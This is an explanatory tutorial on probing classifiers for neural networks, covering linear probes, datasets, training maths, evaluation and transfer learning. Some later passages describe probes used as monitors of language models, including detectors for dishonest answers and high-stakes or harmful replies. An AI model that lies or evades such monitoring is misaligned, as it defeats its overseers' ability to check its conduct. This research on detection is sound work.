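# Probing neural networks: testing what a representation encodes with a simple classifier

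## What is a probe?

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network carries in its internal calculations. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through many intermediate lists of numbers. The network learns how to compute these numbers during training, and a person can tell almost nothing by looking at them. To find out whether a list reflects some property of the input, a researcher runs labelled examples through the network, records the numbers at a chosen point, and trains a small separate model, called a probe, to predict the labels from those numbers alone. If the probe predicts well on examples it wasn't trained on, the property is *decodable* from the numbers, but the network may not use it.

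*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces the first such studies to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on vectors for single words. Probes have since become some of the most common tools for studying the inside of networks, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

For example, a probe can test whether the tense of a sentence's main verb can be predicted from the list of numbers a network computes for that sentence. In "The man who lives next door sold his car", the main verb is "sold", so the correct answer is past, even though "lives" is in the present.

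### From a sentence to a vector

The smallest working part of a network is the unit. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Many units side by side make a layer, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. The numbers a network computes for an input at some point inside it form a vector. Researchers call this vector a *representation* or, equivalently, an *embedding* of the input, and they call the individual numbers *activations*.

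Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more of them, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain. Each block computes two updates for every token. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward step transforms each token's vector on its own. The block adds both updates to the vector that came in:

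vector after the block = vector before the block + attention update + feedforward update

The vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the blocks up to that point have added. The word "bank", for instance, starts with the same vector in every sentence. If "pond" appears earlier in the sentence, the attention steps can mix in information from it, and the later vectors for "bank" can reflect the side of a pond rather than a financial institution. A probe can take its input from the vector at any depth, although only the vector from the last block goes on to the part of the model that picks the next token.

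Image networks work similarly on pixels or small square patches. Text and image networks often produce one vector per piece of the input, while the question concerns the whole input. Researchers then have to combine the vectors, for example by averaging the word vectors or keeping the largest value at each position across all of them. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026), a study of image networks, averages the patch vectors into one vector per image.

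The weights in all these layers start out random. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The desired output may be the next word of a text or the German translation of an English sentence, and need not involve labels for tense. After training, a researcher can *freeze* the network, which means leaving its weights unchanged from then on. Freezing matters for probing because it ensures that training the probe doesn't change the vectors.

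### The three steps

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of methods for interpreting the inner structure of networks, divide probing into three steps:

1. Obtain a dataset whose examples vary in the quality of interest.
2. Run the examples through the network to get their embeddings.
3. Train a model on the embeddings and see whether it can learn the quality.

A probe tests whether one particular representation encodes a given quality. If the result is negative at one layer, other layers may still encode it.

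Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, tested whether a range of networks encode tense. They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a collection of books and used an automatic parser to label each main verb as past or present. They trained the probe on 100,000 sentences and tested it on 10,000, half of them past and half present. No main-verb form appeared in both the training and test sentences. Otherwise a probe could score well by memorising that "sold" is a past form, and its success would be little evidence that the network encodes tense in general.

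In the second step, they passed the sentences through encoders, networks that turn a sentence into one vector of fixed length, including one trained to translate English into German. In the third step, the probe received only the vectors, not the words or the parser's analysis. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The probe reached 90.5% on vectors from the best of the German translation encoders, although that encoder had been trained without tense labels. Conneau and colleagues take such a result to mean that the encoder stores "readable tense information" in its embeddings.

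The word "probe" for this kind of classifier goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016). In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, they compare their classifiers to thermometers measuring temperature at different places. They attached a separate probe at each of many points in a trained image network and trained it to predict what the picture showed. In ResNet-50, a network for recognising objects in photographs, the probe after the first of sixteen blocks was wrong on 94% of the test images, and the probe after the last block was wrong on 31%. Training the probes did not change the network's weights.

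### A flat boundary between two classes

A classifier is a model that sorts its inputs into classes, here past and present tense. The simplest kind is easiest to understand as geometry. A vector of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, with one number giving the position across and the other the position up. A vector of 1,000 numbers is a point in a space with 1,000 axes. Nobody can picture that space, but the same arithmetic applies. Every sentence in the dataset becomes one such point. We can think of the past-tense sentences as black dots and the present-tense sentences as white ones.

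A linear classifier divides this space with a flat boundary. On paper the boundary is a straight line, in three dimensions it is a plane, and beyond that mathematicians speak of a hyperplane. Everything on one side counts as past and everything on the other as present. The rule takes one line of arithmetic, where $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the activations, $w_1$ to $w_n$ the probe's weights and $b$ a constant:

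$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n + b$$

If $s$ is above zero, the probe predicts "past"; otherwise, it predicts "present". Suppose each vector has only two activations, and the probe has weights 2 and −1 and constant −1. A sentence at (2, 1) has $s$ = 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so the probe predicts "past". A sentence at (0, 1) has $s$ = 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, so it predicts "present". Training the probe means searching for weights and a constant that separate the black dots from the white dots as well as the data allow.

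A *linear probe* is a linear classifier used as a probe. Because it weighs all the activations together, it can detect a property that many units encode jointly, which someone inspecting the units one by one could easily miss. Its weights also define a direction in the space, along which points become more "past" by the probe's measure. Many researchers suspect that networks represent many concepts as directions like this. Barez and colleagues, who review the evidence, regard the idea as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

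An *MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe* has one or more hidden layers of its own between the vector and the answer, so its boundary can curve. This lets it separate classes that no flat boundary can, such as black dots at two opposite corners of a square and white dots at the other two.

### Other names, and two neighbouring methods

This procedure has several names, partly because several groups developed it at about the same time. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained classifiers to recover a sentence's length, words and word order from its vector. The tasks were "auxiliary" because they were used to compare ways of making sentence vectors, and nobody needed the answers themselves.

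The term "diagnostic classifier" comes from *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017), which shows that a probe can test a fairly detailed hypothesis. Hupkes and colleagues trained a small network to solve spelled-out sums, such as "(five minus ((two minus three) plus seven))", one word at a time. The network could work out each bracket separately, in which case it should be storing −1 after the word "three". Or it could keep a running total of the whole expression, which is 6 at that point. They trained one probe to predict the bracket values and another to predict the running totals. On 5,000 long sums, the predictions correlated with the true running totals at 0.95 and with the true bracket values at only 0.52, so the running total described the network's method much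 better. They chose linear probes so that the probes would read out information already in the network rather than do the sums themselves.

In image research, probing is usually called "linear probing" or "linear evaluation", and the probe's accuracy tends to serve as a measure of the overall quality of the network's features. In *Morphology classification for galaxies in the Kilo Degree Survey* (2026), for example, a network learns from unlabelled pictures of galaxies, and a classifier on top of the frozen network then sorts the galaxies by shape. In the tense example, by contrast, the probe tests for one property, and its accuracy doesn't show whether the vectors are good for anything else.

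Probing differs from *fine-tuning*, though both start from a trained network and a set of labelled examples. Fine-tuning continues training the network's own weights on the new task, while probing leaves them fixed and trains a separate classifier. Image researchers often do both. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) reports one test that trains a linear classifier on a frozen network and another that fine-tunes the full model on a small share of the labelled images. Both methods produce an accuracy figure, but the figures measure different things. A fine-tuned network that classifies tense correctly may have learned the distinction during fine-tuning, whereas a probe has to rely on vectors that were fixed before the labels were introduced.

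The other related method is to study a network's outputs. For example, a researcher could evaluate the translation network's German sentences or ask a chatbot which tense a verb is in. Such tests are easy to run and reveal a lot about what a system does. However, they do not show at which layer the information is available, and they miss anything the network computes that never affects the output. A probe can find such information in a particular layer, but it does not show whether the information affects the network's behaviour.

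### Original model, probing dataset and probe

A probing experiment produces one number, say 90.5%, that depends on more than the network being studied. Belinkov's review separates the parts that contribute to it. The *original model* $f$ is the network under study, trained on an original dataset $D_O$ to map an input $x$ to an output. Its representation of $x$ at layer $l$ is $f_l(x)$. The *probing dataset* $D_P$ pairs inputs with values of the property $z$. The probe $g$ predicts $z$ from $f_l(x)$.

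| Symbol | Name | In the tense experiment |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ | original model | the network that translates English into German |
| $D_O$ | original dataset | about two million sentences with their translations |
| $f_l(x)$ | representation | the vector for one sentence |
| $D_P$ | probing dataset | the sentences from books, labelled past or present |
| $g$ | probe | an MLP that guesses the tense from the vector |

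Belinkov writes the probe's score as $\text{PERF}(g, f, D_O, D_P)$ because it depends on the probe $g$, the original model $f$, the original dataset $D_O$ and the probing dataset $D_P$. The original dataset affects the score only through the original model, so an experimenter can vary three things: the model, the probing dataset and the probe.

The results of Conneau and colleagues show how a probe's score depends on the representation. With the same sentences and the same type of probe, the score was 90.5% for the German translation encoder and 86.7% for an encoder of the same design trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The second encoder's score fell to 79.7% when the sentence vector was the network's last state instead of the largest value at each position.

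The probing dataset also influences the result, though less visibly. In 95.2% of the tense test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. A probe that detected only the most common tense, without identifying the main verb, would therefore be right nearly every time. Averaged word vectors, which don't directly record word order, reached 89.1%. The same network with the same type of probe might well do worse on a harder dataset, full of sentences like the one about the man next door.

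The score also depends on the probe. Suppose a network placed its past-tense sentences at two opposite corners of a square and its present-tense sentences at the other two, with equal numbers at each corner. The best linear probe would misclassify a quarter of the sentences, while an MLP probe could classify them all correctly. Someone who saw only the two scores might conclude that they came from two networks, one of which encodes tense better, even though the vectors are identical. A low score may therefore mean that the probe is too simple, and a high score may be partly due to computation the probe learned to do. The score alone is not enough to tell which of the three parts is responsible for it.

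## How is a probe built and tested?

Building a probe requires choosing the examples, the vectors and the training method, and a careless choice of any of these can produce a high score that has little to do with the network. Tense is a useful example because two groups have described their experiments on it in detail. Conneau and colleagues probed sentence encoders, and Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, trained tense probes on two transformer language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

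### The dataset

The examples should vary in tense, and as far as possible nothing else in them should correlate with tense. The classes should also be about the same size. If 80% of the sentences were in the past tense, a probe that always predicted "past" would be right 80% of the time without using the vectors. Klerings and colleagues added the future tense and also labelled aspect, which is the difference between "drove" and "was driving". Their original annotated corpus had fewer than ten sentences for some combinations of tense and aspect. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to write more sentences for the rare classes and removed surplus ones from the common classes, which left 348 training sentences for each tense.

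Even with balanced classes, a probe may be able to predict the label from some other property. A quick check is to train a classifier on that property alone. Conneau and colleagues trained one on only the number of words in each sentence, and it got the tense right 56.5% of the time, so length can explain very little of the 90.5% that their best translation encoder reached. A classifier that saw which words a sentence contained, but not their order, reached 77.7%. Since the training and test sentences shared no main-verb forms, it relied on the other verbs, which usually have the same tense. Words like "sensed", "lied" and "announced" were strongly associated with the past class.

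Klerings and colleagues removed this clue by keeping only sentences with a single verb. This made the task easier in another way, because the probe never had to distinguish the main verb from other verbs. Another option is to write pairs such as "The man next door sold his car" and "The man next door sells his car", which match in length and in every word but the verb. Both sentences in a pair should then go into the same set, either training or test. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which uses pairs of immediate and long-term answers to the same question, splits its data this way, which prevents the probe from exploiting the question text that the two examples share.

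Sentences written by a language model need particular care because their wording can give away the label. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, wanted a probe that recognises conversations in which an AI's answer could lead to serious harm. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, a few telltale words distinguished the two groups. So they had the model first invent situations and then write messages about them in different tones, lengths and languages. They also trained a classifier on word counts alone and used it to filter out examples in which words like "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label.

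The labels can be wrong too. A member of the Conneau team checked 200 of the automatic parser's tense labels by hand and found 85% of them correct. The probe's 90.5% therefore measures its agreement with the parser. A probe can agree with the parser more often than the parser is correct if it learns some of the parser's regular mistakes. Conneau and colleagues suspect this happened with an encoder they had trained to reproduce the parser's output.

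Some researchers avoid annotation by constructing examples with known labels. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 ordinary sentences, damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and labelled the damaged copies ungrammatical. When a language model checked a sample, it classified 93.72% of the damaged sentences as ungrammatical, so about one in sixteen may be mislabelled.

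### From sentences to stored vectors

A transformer computes a vector for every token at every layer, and the researcher must choose which ones to give the probe. Researchers can't reliably know the best layer in advance, so most train a probe at each layer and compare the results. Klerings and colleagues could predict tense well from the starting vectors, before the first block, presumably because English verbs usually show their tense in their form. Deeper layers did better, especially on verb forms that span several words, such as "has been driving". Wang and colleagues generally found the middle layers best for grammaticality, and McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in the model they probed.

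The next choice is how to get one sentence vector from many token vectors. Most current language models process text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole sentence. Wang and colleagues use that vector. But McKenzie and colleagues found that the last token consistently did poorly for detecting high-stakes conversations. Methods that used all the tokens did best, including a plain average and an "attention probe", which learns how much weight to give each token. The researchers think this is because the evidence for high stakes is often spread across a whole conversation.

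For tense, Klerings and colleagues compared the last token's vector, the average of all the token vectors, their sum, and their sum divided by the square root of the number of tokens. The plain sum and the square-root version did best, possibly because averaging dilutes the verb. In a sentence of 25 tokens, the verb's vector has a weight of 1/25 in the average and 1/5 in the square-root version.

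Many researchers then standardise the vectors. For each activation, they subtract its mean over the training examples and divide by its standard deviation, so that all activations vary on the same scale. This matters because most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights. An activation that ranges from −0.01 to 0.01 needs a weight 100 times as large as one that ranges from −1 to 1 to have the same effect on the score, and if the penalty is squared, it is 10,000 times as large. Without standardisation, the probe would tend to rely on activations that vary a lot, whether or not they are the most informative. The means and standard deviations should come from the training data only. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* saves them with each probe and reuses them when applying the probe to new data.

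Because the network is frozen, each sentence has to go through it only once. The same study stores one vector per prompt and layer. With 600 prompts, 36 layers and 2,560 activations per vector, this comes to about 55 million numbers, or 110 megabytes at two bytes each, which fits easily on an ordinary laptop. Storing every token separately takes much more space. For 100,000 sentences of 15 tokens each, the same network would produce about 276 gigabytes, so it is usually better to combine each sentence's token vectors before saving.

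### Training a logistic regression probe

The most common linear probe is *logistic regression*. It takes the score $s$ of a linear classifier and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function:

$$p = \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 for large positive scores and 0 for large negative ones. For example, suppose a probe for the past tense uses two activations, with weights $w = (2, -1)$ and constant $b = 0$. A sentence with activations (1, 0.5) scores 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the probability of "past" is 0.82. A sentence with activations (0.2, 1) scores 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so the probability of "past" is 0.35 and the probe predicts "present".

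Training needs a measure of how wrong these probabilities are, called the *loss*. If $y_i$ is 1 for a past-tense sentence and 0 for a present-tense one, and there are $N$ training sentences, the loss is

$$J = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

This is the form Wang and colleagues give for their grammaticality probe. The first part is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer. Suppose the first sentence is in the past tense and the second is in the present. The probe gave the correct answers probabilities of 0.82 and 0.65, so the losses are 0.20 and 0.44, or 0.32 on average. If the second sentence had been in the past tense, its loss would have been 1.04, because the probe gave that answer a probability of only 0.35.

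The second part is the *L2 penalty*, the sum of the squared weights times a constant $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses. Doubling the weights to (4, −2) leaves the boundary between past and present and every prediction unchanged, but it makes the probabilities more extreme and lowers the average loss from 0.32 to 0.16. Without a penalty, training would therefore keep enlarging the weights. Doubling them also raises the sum of their squares from 5 to 20. With $\alpha$ = 0.02, the total of loss and penalty then rises from 0.42 to 0.56, so training favors the smaller weights.

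A program finds the best weights by small steps. At each step it computes how the loss would change with each weight,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)\,h_i + 2\alpha w$$

where $h_i$ is the vector of sentence $i$, and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. Sentences that the probe gets badly wrong have a large $p_i - y_i$ and so move the weights most. For the two sentences above, leaving out the penalty, a step of size 1 changes the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.06, −1.13). The loss has no false valleys in which the search could get stuck, which is one reason researchers like this probe. With three or more classes, such as past, present and future, the probe computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

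The strength of the penalty can matter a good deal when there are few examples. The software library scikit-learn sets it with a number $C$, where a smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), which tests whether five language models represent security flaws in code, tried $C$ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The smallest did best for all five models. Since no smaller value was tried, an even stronger penalty might do better.

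Readers should also check that a probe described as linear is linear. The teaching code in Carpentries Incubator's *Explainability methods* describes its probe as a simple linear classifier, but the probe has a hidden layer with a nonlinear function, which makes it an MLP.

### Simpler probes

A *difference-of-means* probe needs no search for weights. The researcher averages the vectors of the past-tense sentences, averages those of the present-tense sentences, and subtracts:

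$$\theta = \mu_{\text{past}} - \mu_{\text{present}}$$

If the averages are (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), then $\theta$ = (1, −0.5), which is the same direction as (2, −1). The probe multiplies each activation in a new vector by the matching entry of $\theta$, adds the products, and compares the sum with 0.625, the value at the midpoint between the two averages. The sentence at (1, 0.5) gets 0.75, which is above 0.625, so the probe labels it past. The sentence at (0.2, 1) gets −0.3 and is labeled present.

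The difference of means, $\theta$, is fast to compute and has no penalty to tune, but it ignores how the vectors spread around their averages. Suppose that sentences vary widely along some direction because of their topic, and that the past-tense sentences happen to lean slightly to one side. The difference of means will then include some of that direction, and topic will add noise to every score. *Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) corrects for this by multiplying $\theta$ by the inverse of the covariance matrix, a table of how the activations vary together within the classes. This reduces the weight of directions with large unrelated variation. For vectors of 4,096 activations, however, the table has more than eight million distinct entries, which are hard to estimate from a thousand sentences. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares these two methods with logistic regression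 on truthful and untruthful text, and settles on logistic regression with activations averaged across tokens.

*Nearest-neighbour* probing has no weights. To classify a sentence, the program finds the training vectors closest to it and takes a vote among their labels. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), a study of image networks, uses the 20 nearest neighbours alongside an ordinary linear probe. The boundary between classes can take any shape, so the method could handle classes at opposite corners of a square. But it depends heavily on distance. If tense accounts for only a small part of the difference between two sentence vectors, a sentence's nearest neighbours may share its topic rather than its tense.

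Researchers can also probe without labels by *clustering* the vectors. A program such as k-means places a chosen number of centres among the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until little changes. The researcher compares the resulting clusters with the known tenses. A match suggests that tense is among the most prominent differences between the vectors. A mismatch is much less informative, because the clusters may reflect length or topic even when tense is easy to read along another direction.

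Klerings and colleagues, for example, projected the starting vectors onto directions they had found for each tense and computed a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie much closer to their own class than to any other. The score was 0.39 for Qwen and 0.27 for Llama, so the groups were fairly loose even along directions chosen to show tense. Linear probes could still predict tense well from the same layer.

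Paired examples make unlabelled probing more precise. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) runs each question through a language model twice, once with a positive answer such as "Yes" appended and once with a negative one. It subtracts each group's average vector from the vectors in that group, which removes most of the difference due to the added word, and then finds the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. This direction is used as the probe and is intended to separate correct from incorrect answers. The study compares it with a random probe and one trained with labels.

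### Why the test examples must be new

Despite its simplicity, a linear probe can easily memorise its training data in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even in two dimensions, if three points are not all on one line, there are eight ways to colour them black or white, and a straight line can separate the colours in all eight cases. For the four corners of a square, a line can separate the colours in 14 of the 16 possible labellings. It fails only in the two where one pair of opposite corners is black and the other pair is white.

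The general rule comes from a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965, which *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) restates for boundaries through the origin. Allowing a constant $b$ works like adding one dimension, so for $N$ points in $d$ dimensions the number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

This assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment, such as three on one line. When $N$ is at most $d + 1$, the formula gives $2^N$, the number of possible labellings. A linear probe on vectors with 4,096 activations can therefore fit 1,000 such examples perfectly, even with random labels.

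The tense experiment of Klerings and colleagues falls in this range. They had 1,044 training sentences, and Llama-3.1-8B's vectors have 4,096 activations. A perfect score on the training sentences would have been no evidence of anything. The informative result is that the best probe scored 1.0 on 281 sentences from a different source. (Their measure, F1, combines how many of the probe's "past" answers are right with how many of the past sentences it finds.)

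Collecting a few more examples than dimensions does not remove the problem. Cover also showed that, with random labels, a flat boundary can almost always separate a large dataset until the examples outnumber the dimensions by about two to one, as Candès and Sur (2018) recount in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*. For 4,096 activations, that means roughly 8,000 examples. Candès and Sur also prove that, for normally distributed data, perfect separation persists with even more examples when the labels depend on the vectors. Whenever the training data separate perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty has no best solution, because larger weights always lower the loss.

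A penalty gives the search an end point, but the researcher can only find out whether the probe has learned tense or memorised sentences by testing it on new ones. A probe that had memorised labels assigned by coin toss would be right about half the time on new sentences.

### Accuracy, AUROC and error bars

The simplest score is *accuracy*, the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly. It works well when the classes are balanced. But if only one email in a hundred is spam, a useless probe that never predicts "spam" is still 99% accurate.

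*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this by asking only whether the probe ranks examples in the right order. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. With $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative examples,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{n_+\, n_-}$$

where each pair contains one positive and one negative example. Suppose two past-tense sentences score 1.5 and −0.2, and two present-tense sentences score 0.3 and −0.6. Of the four pairs, only −0.2 against 0.3 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A probe that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1. Wang and colleagues use AUROC because some of their test sets contain unequal numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and because it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

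AUROC can hide a weakness because it doesn't depend on a single threshold, while anyone who uses the probe to make decisions needs one. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. On their test datasets, it caught just 43% of high-stakes conversations at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of harmless ones.

Any score from a limited number of test examples is also uncertain. If a probe has accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent examples, the standard error is

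$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. For 900 correct answers out of 1,000, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points, so the result is 90% give or take 1.9 points. Quadrupling the number of test examples halves the uncertainty.

With 10,000 test sentences, the 90.5% accuracy reported by Conneau and colleagues is uncertain by about 0.6 points, so its lead over the 89.1% for averaged word vectors is probably real, though small. They checked the parser's labels on only 200 sentences, so the true share of correct labels could be anywhere between about 80% and 90%. In the code-security study, the probes were 72% to 77% accurate on 152 test examples. Each of these figures is uncertain by about seven points, so they don't show which of the five models is best. But when asked directly, the same models were right only 49%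 to 52% of the time, and sampling error can't explain a gap that large between the probes and the direct answers.

Some published error bars show how much results vary between training runs. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, computed theirs by training each probe three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during training. Such error bars can be very narrow even if the test set is tiny, because they leave out uncertainty from the choice of test examples.

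### Picking the best layer

Comparing many probes on the test set and reporting the best one produces a score that is too high. Suppose a network has 32 layers, and a probe on any of them would be exactly 85% accurate on unlimited data. On 1,000 test sentences, some probes will score a little above 85% by luck and others a little below. If their errors were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 87% on average, or about 92% with only 100 test sentences. Neighbouring layers compute similar vectors, so their probes tend to make the same errors, which reduces the overestimate but does not eliminate it.

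The usual solution is a third set of examples, the *validation set*. Conneau and colleagues used 10,000 validation sentences to choose the penalty, the number of hidden units and other settings, and kept the 10,000 test sentences for the final score.

When data are scarce, *cross-validation* makes better use of them. The researcher divides the training data into, for example, five parts, trains the probe on four and scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for scoring. The researcher then uses the average score to choose between layers and settings. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* chooses the layer, pooling and penalty this way and uses its 152 separate examples only after making these choices.

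The same kind of leak can occur inside a probe. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) trains a linear probe on each of up to 59 layers, then trains a second classifier to combine their scores. If the second classifier were trained on scores for sentences that the layer probes had trained on, nearly all of those scores could look perfect, for the reason Cover's theorem gives, and the classifier could not distinguish good layers from bad ones. The study therefore uses nested cross-validation. An inner round within each training portion ensures that every score passed to the second classifier comes from a probe that was not trained on the sentence being scored, and an outer round provides the final test.

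### How many examples does a probe need?

How much training data a probe needs depends mostly on the property it is meant to detect. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained linear probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. The probes had to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, or replies that followed the user's instructions. Checkervarty tested them on fourteen separate datasets and repeated each training size with up to eight different samples.

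When the prompts described the kinds of conversation in the test data, the high-stakes probes improved little beyond 110 to 170 training examples, and the harmful-reply probes improved little beyond 110 to 350. The instruction probes needed at least 350, and two of the four were still improving at 590. Cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by at most 0.06 for the high-stakes and harmful-reply probes and by up to 0.21 for the instruction probes.

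To compare the learning curves, Checkervarty fitted each with the formula

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-k}}$$

in which $A(n)$ is the AUROC after $n$ examples, $L$ the starting level, $U$ the level that the curve approaches, and $k$ its steepness. At $n = m$ the fraction equals exactly half of $U - L$, so $m$ is the number of examples that brings half of the possible gain. The median was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following.

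Checkervarty found that when a probe trained and tested on a single kind of conversation, half of the gain took only about 7 to 11 generated examples for all three properties, so instruction-following is not simply harder to learn. The properties differed in how much training on one kind of conversation helped with the others. A reply can fail to follow instructions because it refuses a harmless request or because it contradicts a document the user supplied, and examples of one failure do little to help a probe recognise the other. Probes trained on one kind and tested on the rest reached a typical AUROC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations but only 0.80 for instruction-following.

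This suggests listing the kinds of example the property covers, collecting a few dozen of each, and measuring how well a probe trained on one kind works on the others. For tense, the kinds might be questions, statements, and sentences with several verbs. If probes transfer poorly between kinds, each kind needs its own training examples. The exact numbers are less certain, since the study covers only three properties and mostly one type of probe.

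Sometimes examples of one class are rare. A company that monitors an AI system for dishonesty, for instance, may have thousands of honest answers and only a handful of confirmed lies. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026; first presented at a 2025 workshop) asked whether it is better in such cases to train on equal numbers from each class or to use all the negative examples. They tested this on spam detection, with 1,750 negatives, and on detecting dishonest answers from a language model, with 340. For their linear probes, they weighted the loss so that both classes counted equally overall. With 10 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, each spam email counts 175 times as much as each ordinary one.

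Using all the negatives helped when there were between 1 and 10 positive examples. For the five best probes, it raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty on test sets with equal numbers of both classes. With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage almost disappeared. It also did not clearly carry over from emails to text messages, where the AUROC rose slightly but the probes caught fewer spam messages at a false-alarm rate of 1%. For their main results, the researchers fixed the probes' settings in advance, because someone with five positive examples cannot spare any for a validation set.

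Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Using ten or twenty times as many positive examples generally made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the style of the generated text, and some of the generated emails were nearly identical. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, so a handful of examples may not be enough to detect subtler kinds of misconduct.

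## Why does a probe count as a test of transfer learning?

*Transfer learning* means using what a model learned on one task to do another. A network trained to recognise everyday objects, for instance, can be a good starting point for telling bird species apart. Researchers call the first round of training *pretraining*. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) describes one way to reuse the pretrained network, which is to freeze it and train another, usually smaller, model on top.

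A linear probe is a very restricted version of this approach, because it can learn only a weighted sum of the activations. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a survey, calls it the simplest and least resource-intensive form of transfer learning. The survey focuses mainly on performing the new task. Räuker and colleagues instead describe transfer learning as a test of the embeddings. If a small readout is enough for the new task, the embeddings probably already carried the relevant information.

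### What success with a frozen network shows

A probe can test transfer learning because the probe itself can learn only a little. If a linear probe can tell bird species apart in photographs it wasn't trained on, the frozen network's vectors must already separate the species fairly well. The network probably acquired that ability in pretraining.

This assumes that the probe could not have done as well without the pretraining. Suppose a network copied the pixels of each photograph into its output vector. A large enough classifier could still learn to recognise birds, but its success would be due to its own training. Even a network with random weights passes on some information, since it usually turns different images into different vectors. The assumption is safer for simple probes, and researchers can check it by training the same probe on the outputs of an untrained network.

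*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) reports such a comparison for BYOL, the paper's method for training image networks without labels. The comparison used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. A linear classifier on the frozen BYOL network identified the right category for 74.3% of the test images. A linear classifier on an untrained network was right for 1.4%, and guessing would be right for about 0.1%. Almost all of the 74.3% therefore depended on pretraining.

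It is harder to tell from a fine-tuned score whether pretraining helped. On a dataset of car models, the BYOL network reached 91.6% after fine-tuning, but a network of the same design that started from random weights reached 91.4%, so BYOL's high score is almost no evidence that it did. With linear classifiers on frozen networks, BYOL reached 67.8% and Grill and colleagues' reproduction of SimCLR, an earlier method, reached 49.3%. Fine-tuning shrank that gap from 18.5 points to 0.2.

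*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), a study of whether language models learn who did what to whom in a sentence, combines the three scores in one formula:

$$E = \frac{F_{\text{frozen}} - F_{\text{random}}}{F_{\text{full}} - F_{\text{random}}}$$

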